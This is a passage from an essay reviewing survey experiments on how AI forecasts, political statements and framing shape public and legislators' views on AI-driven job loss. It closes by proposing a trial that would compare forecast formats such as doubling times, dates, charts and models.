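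Menon and Zhang suggest that the 2060 forecast worried people because it seemed more credible than imminent disruption. They did not test this, and a significant effect for one date but not another doesn't establish that the two dates had different effects. If the groups were equal in size, each had 610 people, and a comparison of two groups would reliably detect only differences of about 0.16 standard deviations or more. *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* also gives some reason to doubt their explanation, because it reports that the median American adult in 2023 already expected AI to become general and then superhuman soon. However, the survey left those terms undefined, and expecting capable AI is different from expecting to lose a job.

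Respondents may also have believed the forecast without changing their policy preferences. Someone who accepted the 2026 date could reasonably reject retraining, because a new programme would barely have started by then, or oppose a basic income because of its cost. 2026 is nearly over and AI has not replaced workers across those professions, so respondents who ignored the earliest date judged it better than those who believed it.

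Zhang had reported similar results from three earlier experiments, summarised in the Berkman Klein Center's *No rage against machines* (2019). Raising awareness of workplace automation did not increase support for policies to prepare workers. *Future Shock or Future Shrug* also fits a wider finding that making a risk feel closer does not necessarily increase support for action against it. *The As-If Machine* (2026) tested this with two long-term policy risks. Participants who wrote an imagined episode with an AI's help felt closer to the risk than those who read an expert's text, by 0.36 and 0.38 standard deviations in two experiments, but the effect on their attitudes was less reliable.

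### Why a repeat might come out differently

AI systems have improved a great deal since Menon and Zhang's fieldwork. METR's 80% time horizon rose from 15 minutes in March 2025, a year after the fieldwork, to 1.5 hours by 20 April 2026, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. People who run AI companies now warn of job losses. Free Systems' *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* cites Dario Amodei's prediction that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within five years. *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears* (Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues, 2026) reports that the average American worker sees a 20% chance of losing their job to generative AI within two years. Nobody seems to have asked that question in 2024, so it isn't clear how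 much worry has grown.

These changes could make the measured effect larger or smaller if the experiment were repeated. People should now find a date two years away easier to believe, which would strengthen its effect. But most people in a group that reads no date would already have heard such dates in the news, which would shrink the difference between the groups.

### Statements from a fictitious politician

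*Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger experiment, with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. It was published in March 2026 as a discussion paper, without peer review. The fieldwork took place in October and November 2024, so the results can't show how people respond to the AI of 2026.

One group read nothing, while the others read a three-paragraph statement by an invented politician. In the optimistic version, the politician promised higher productivity, new jobs and policies to promote AI. In the pessimistic version, the politician warned of fewer jobs and worse conditions and promised to protect workers. In the balanced version, the politician called the future uncertain, described both sets of effects and promised both kinds of policy. Readers had to answer questions about the statement correctly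 before continuing. The table shows each statement's effects in percentage points, compared with reading nothing.

| Outcome | Optimistic | Balanced | Pessimistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants politicians to intervene | −2.6 | +4.0 | +6.7 |
| Mentions job losses as a reason | −2.9 | +5.5 | +12.1 |
| Willing to sign a petition | −3.0 | −3.5 | No clear effect |

Among people given no statement, 64% wanted politicians to intervene and 45% were willing to sign one of three petitions on AI. The pessimistic and balanced statements raised concern about job losses mostly among people who had started out optimistic. The optimistic statement lowered concern only among people who had started out pessimistic. None of the statements significantly changed how likely people thought they were to lose their own jobs.

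The results for specific policies are harder to interpret. All three statements increased support for regulation, redistribution and education by similar small amounts, although some of the increases were of borderline significance. If people were drawing conclusions from what they read, an optimistic statement and a pessimistic one should have had different effects. Respondents could select as many policies as they liked, so perhaps reading anything about AI made them select more of them.

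The effects had also faded two months later, when Battiston and colleagues questioned 2,991 of the participants again and found no differences between the groups in demand for intervention or support for any policy. With about 750 people per group, they would probably have detected the original 6.7-point effect if it had lasted, but they could easily have missed an effect half that size. Donald Trump had won the American election and the German government had fallen in the meantime, which may have distracted people from AI.

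The experiment shows that the direction of a message about AI can briefly change demands for government action. The statements were political arguments, not trend forecasts, so it doesn't show how a doubling time or a date would affect those demands.

### Persuasion and better judgement

The format of a forecast can change opinions by misleading people. *Framing Effects of AI Unemployment Information* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from seven experiments. Some participants read that AI would replace 77% of human jobs, including jobs in services, manufacturing and agriculture. Others read the same sentence with a share for each sector (24%, 26% and 27%). The shares add up to 77%, so the forecast is identical.

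Participants who saw the shares thought AI unemployment less likely and felt less threatened by it. They also supported AI research more and were more willing to recommend jobs that involve working with AI. Wu and colleagues think that people average the shares when they should add them, which would turn 77% into about 26%. In the fourth experiment, the version with shares seemed less threatening even when it predicted larger job losses, a reaction that is hard to justify. An adviser could quote the forecast accurately and still choose the version with shares to win support for AI research, or the version without them to make people worry.

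Changes in opinion after a persuasive event are equally hard to interpret. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed the audience of a talk and discussion at Harvard. The median estimate of the existential risk from AI "developed unimpeded" rose from 50% to 70%, with the largest changes among people who knew least about the subject. This shift from even odds to 7 to 3 is correct under Bayes' rule if the evidence presented was 2.3 times as likely to exist in a world where the risk is real as in one where it isn't. People whose estimates rose also tended to become more confident, which the paper presents as a sign that they were updating their beliefs. However, a skilled speaker with a weak case could produce the same pattern, and nobody can yet check the estimates against an outcome.

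An experiment can separate the two by giving some people a well-supported forecast and others a badly flawed one, in the same format. Let M be the average number of percentage points by which people move towards a forecast. The format's contribution to judgement is then

D = M(sound) − M(flawed)

Suppose a bare doubling time moves people 15 points towards a forecast whether or not it is sound, while a chart with a range moves them 12 points if the forecast is sound and 3 if it is flawed. The doubling time is more persuasive, but its D is 0 (15 − 15), while the chart's is 9 (12 − 3). In an experiment that used only the sound forecast, the doubling time would look like the better format.

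### Experiments on growth and on legislators

Business researcher Nathan Meikle ran the experiments that come closest to testing an AI trend. The University of Kansas' *People underestimate AI capabilities due to 'exponential growth bias,' study finds* reports that people underestimate AI because they underestimate exponential growth. It adds that they also rejected the unwelcome implications of rapid progress, even when they had predicted the growth rate themselves. If this is right, a format that corrects people's arithmetic may not be enough to change what they expect.

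The Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey contains a similar puzzle. It asked respondents to forecast the longest 80% time horizon by the end of the year, up from 1.5 hours in April, and the date when AI would manage tasks of eight hours or more. The third column below extends each group's expected gain for 2026 in a straight line.

| Group | Median for end of 2026 | Eight hours, by straight line | Eight hours, median answer |
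|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 2028 | 2028 |
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 2028 | 2030 |
| Public | 3 hours | 2029 | 2037 |

The public expected almost as much progress in 2026 as the experts did, but predicted that AI would reach the eight-hour mark eight years later than even linear growth would imply. Exponential growth bias can't explain that delay, because a person with the bias extends a straight line. Many respondents may have expected progress to slow, or may have answered the second question without thinking about the first. The median answers to the two questions may also have come from different people. Still, an adviser who corrects only for neglected compounding would miss most of the gap.

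The closest experiment with legislators tested which kinds of email about AI they would respond to. For *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting*, Schiff and Schiff (2023) worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 American state legislative offices in late 2021, about a year before ChatGPT appeared. Some emails told a story, others offered expert information with fact sheets, and a control group got only background on the think tank. *In shaping AI policy stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024) mentions a story about Robert Williams, who was mistakenly arrested because of facial recognition.

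Emails with expert information got 28% more engagement than the control emails, and emails with stories got 34% more. The difference between the two is too small to rank them. These are relative increases, so a response rate of 10% would become 12.8% or 13.4%. Engagement meant clicking a link, registering for a webinar or attending one. These actions don't show that a legislator's office learned anything, and the experiment did not compare ways of presenting a forecast.

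Two registered trials may add to this evidence. Bottan and Preuss (2026), in *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences*, planned to show 1,500 people one of three videos in June 2026. One explains how technology can replace workers, another explains how it can make them more productive, and the third covers an unrelated economics topic. Half the participants also see the words "Thinking about the advances in AI tools…" before questions about the future and about policy. Near the end, half read that AI may increase the returns on assets owned mainly by the wealthy. The trial will measure expectations about jobs and incomes, support for redistribution, AI regulation and taxes on capital, and whether people sign up for training.

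The registry listed no results in late October. The trial could show whether explaining a causal mechanism changes policy preferences, which matters for formulas because a good one contains such a mechanism. The trial won't compare forecast formats. The other trial, *Anticipating AI*, studies beliefs about technological progress and decisions about learning. Its intervention was due to end in September 2026, but the researchers are keeping the design secret until the study is complete.

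### The missing trial

No published experiment appears to have presented the same AI trend to officials, or to anyone else, as a doubling time, a date, a chart, a set of scenarios and a model. Such an experiment would not be especially difficult to run, except that officials would be hard to recruit.

Inviting officials by email alone would bring in too few to compare five formats. For *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff invited 7,355 state legislators to take a survey in December 2021 and heard back from 129 offices. Split among five formats, that would give about 26 answers each, enough to reliably detect only differences of 0.8 standard deviations or more, and most effects of wording are smaller. Mauro (2026), in *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*, reports on a survey with a similar number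 of respondents. Friedman and colleagues reached 407 officials by running their experiments inside training courses. With that many, a trial could compare two formats and detect differences of about 0.3 standard deviations. A sensible design would therefore test all the formats on a large public sample, then test only a doubling time and a simple model with adjustable parameters on officials and legislative staff, because those two matter most to the choice between a rule of thumb and a formula.

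Every version should be based on the same forecast. For example, the 80% time horizon could be 1.5 hours and double every five months, with a range of three to nine months for the doubling time. The date version would then put eight-hour tasks about 12 months away, with a range of 7 to 22 months. The chart would show the same range as a fan, the scenarios would have probabilities, and the model would let readers change the starting value and the doubling time. Another group should get only "it doubles every five months", because ministers usually hear such a forecast that way. Comparing this group with the one that gets the doubling time, starting value and range would separate the effect of the format from the effect of leaving out the starting value and range.

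The table applies the five tests of policy judgement.

| Test | Task | Sign of better judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding | Estimate the time horizon after 20 months | Answers closer to 24 hours |
| Uncertainty | Give 80% ranges for 20 AI measures due within a year | About 16 ranges contain the result |
| Updating | Give one probability before and after a sound or flawed forecast | A higher D |
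| Choice | Pick a fixed legal limit, a limit with a review date, or a delay | Choices follow the forecast and the person's stated values |
| Trust | Decide whether to consult the forecaster again after a revision | Trust falls only after misses outside the range |

An experiment has to test participants' understanding of uncertainty on many measures, because all participants would be predicting the same events. If 400 people give a range for one time horizon and a surprising model comes out, nearly all of them will look overconfident, however well they understood the forecast. The question about updating must also be worded identically both times, which it was not in the Paris climate experiment.

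When a question asks for a year, a few people name very distant ones, which raises the mean. In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), one set of answers from 377 members of the public had a median of 2050 and a mean of 2118. Researchers should commit to comparing medians before a trial starts.

To test how a format affects choices, researchers should first ask each participant what the law is for and how much a delay would matter to them. They can then show some participants a three-month doubling time and others a nine-month one. A helpful format should make choices differ more between the two groups, in the direction each person's own answers imply. Average support for regulation would not reveal this because it could rise equally in both groups, much as it did after Battiston and colleagues' opposing statements.

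The follow-up should come six to twelve months later. That leaves time for a real revision, since AISI's estimate for hacking tasks fell from eight months to 4.7 months in about three months. It would also show whether effects last longer than those Battiston and colleagues found, which disappeared within two months. Different participants should follow different AI trends, so that some see an outcome that differs from the central forecast but falls within its range, and others see an outcome outside the range. People who have lost faith in the forecaster may not reply to the second survey, so the researchers should report the non-response rate for each format as a result.
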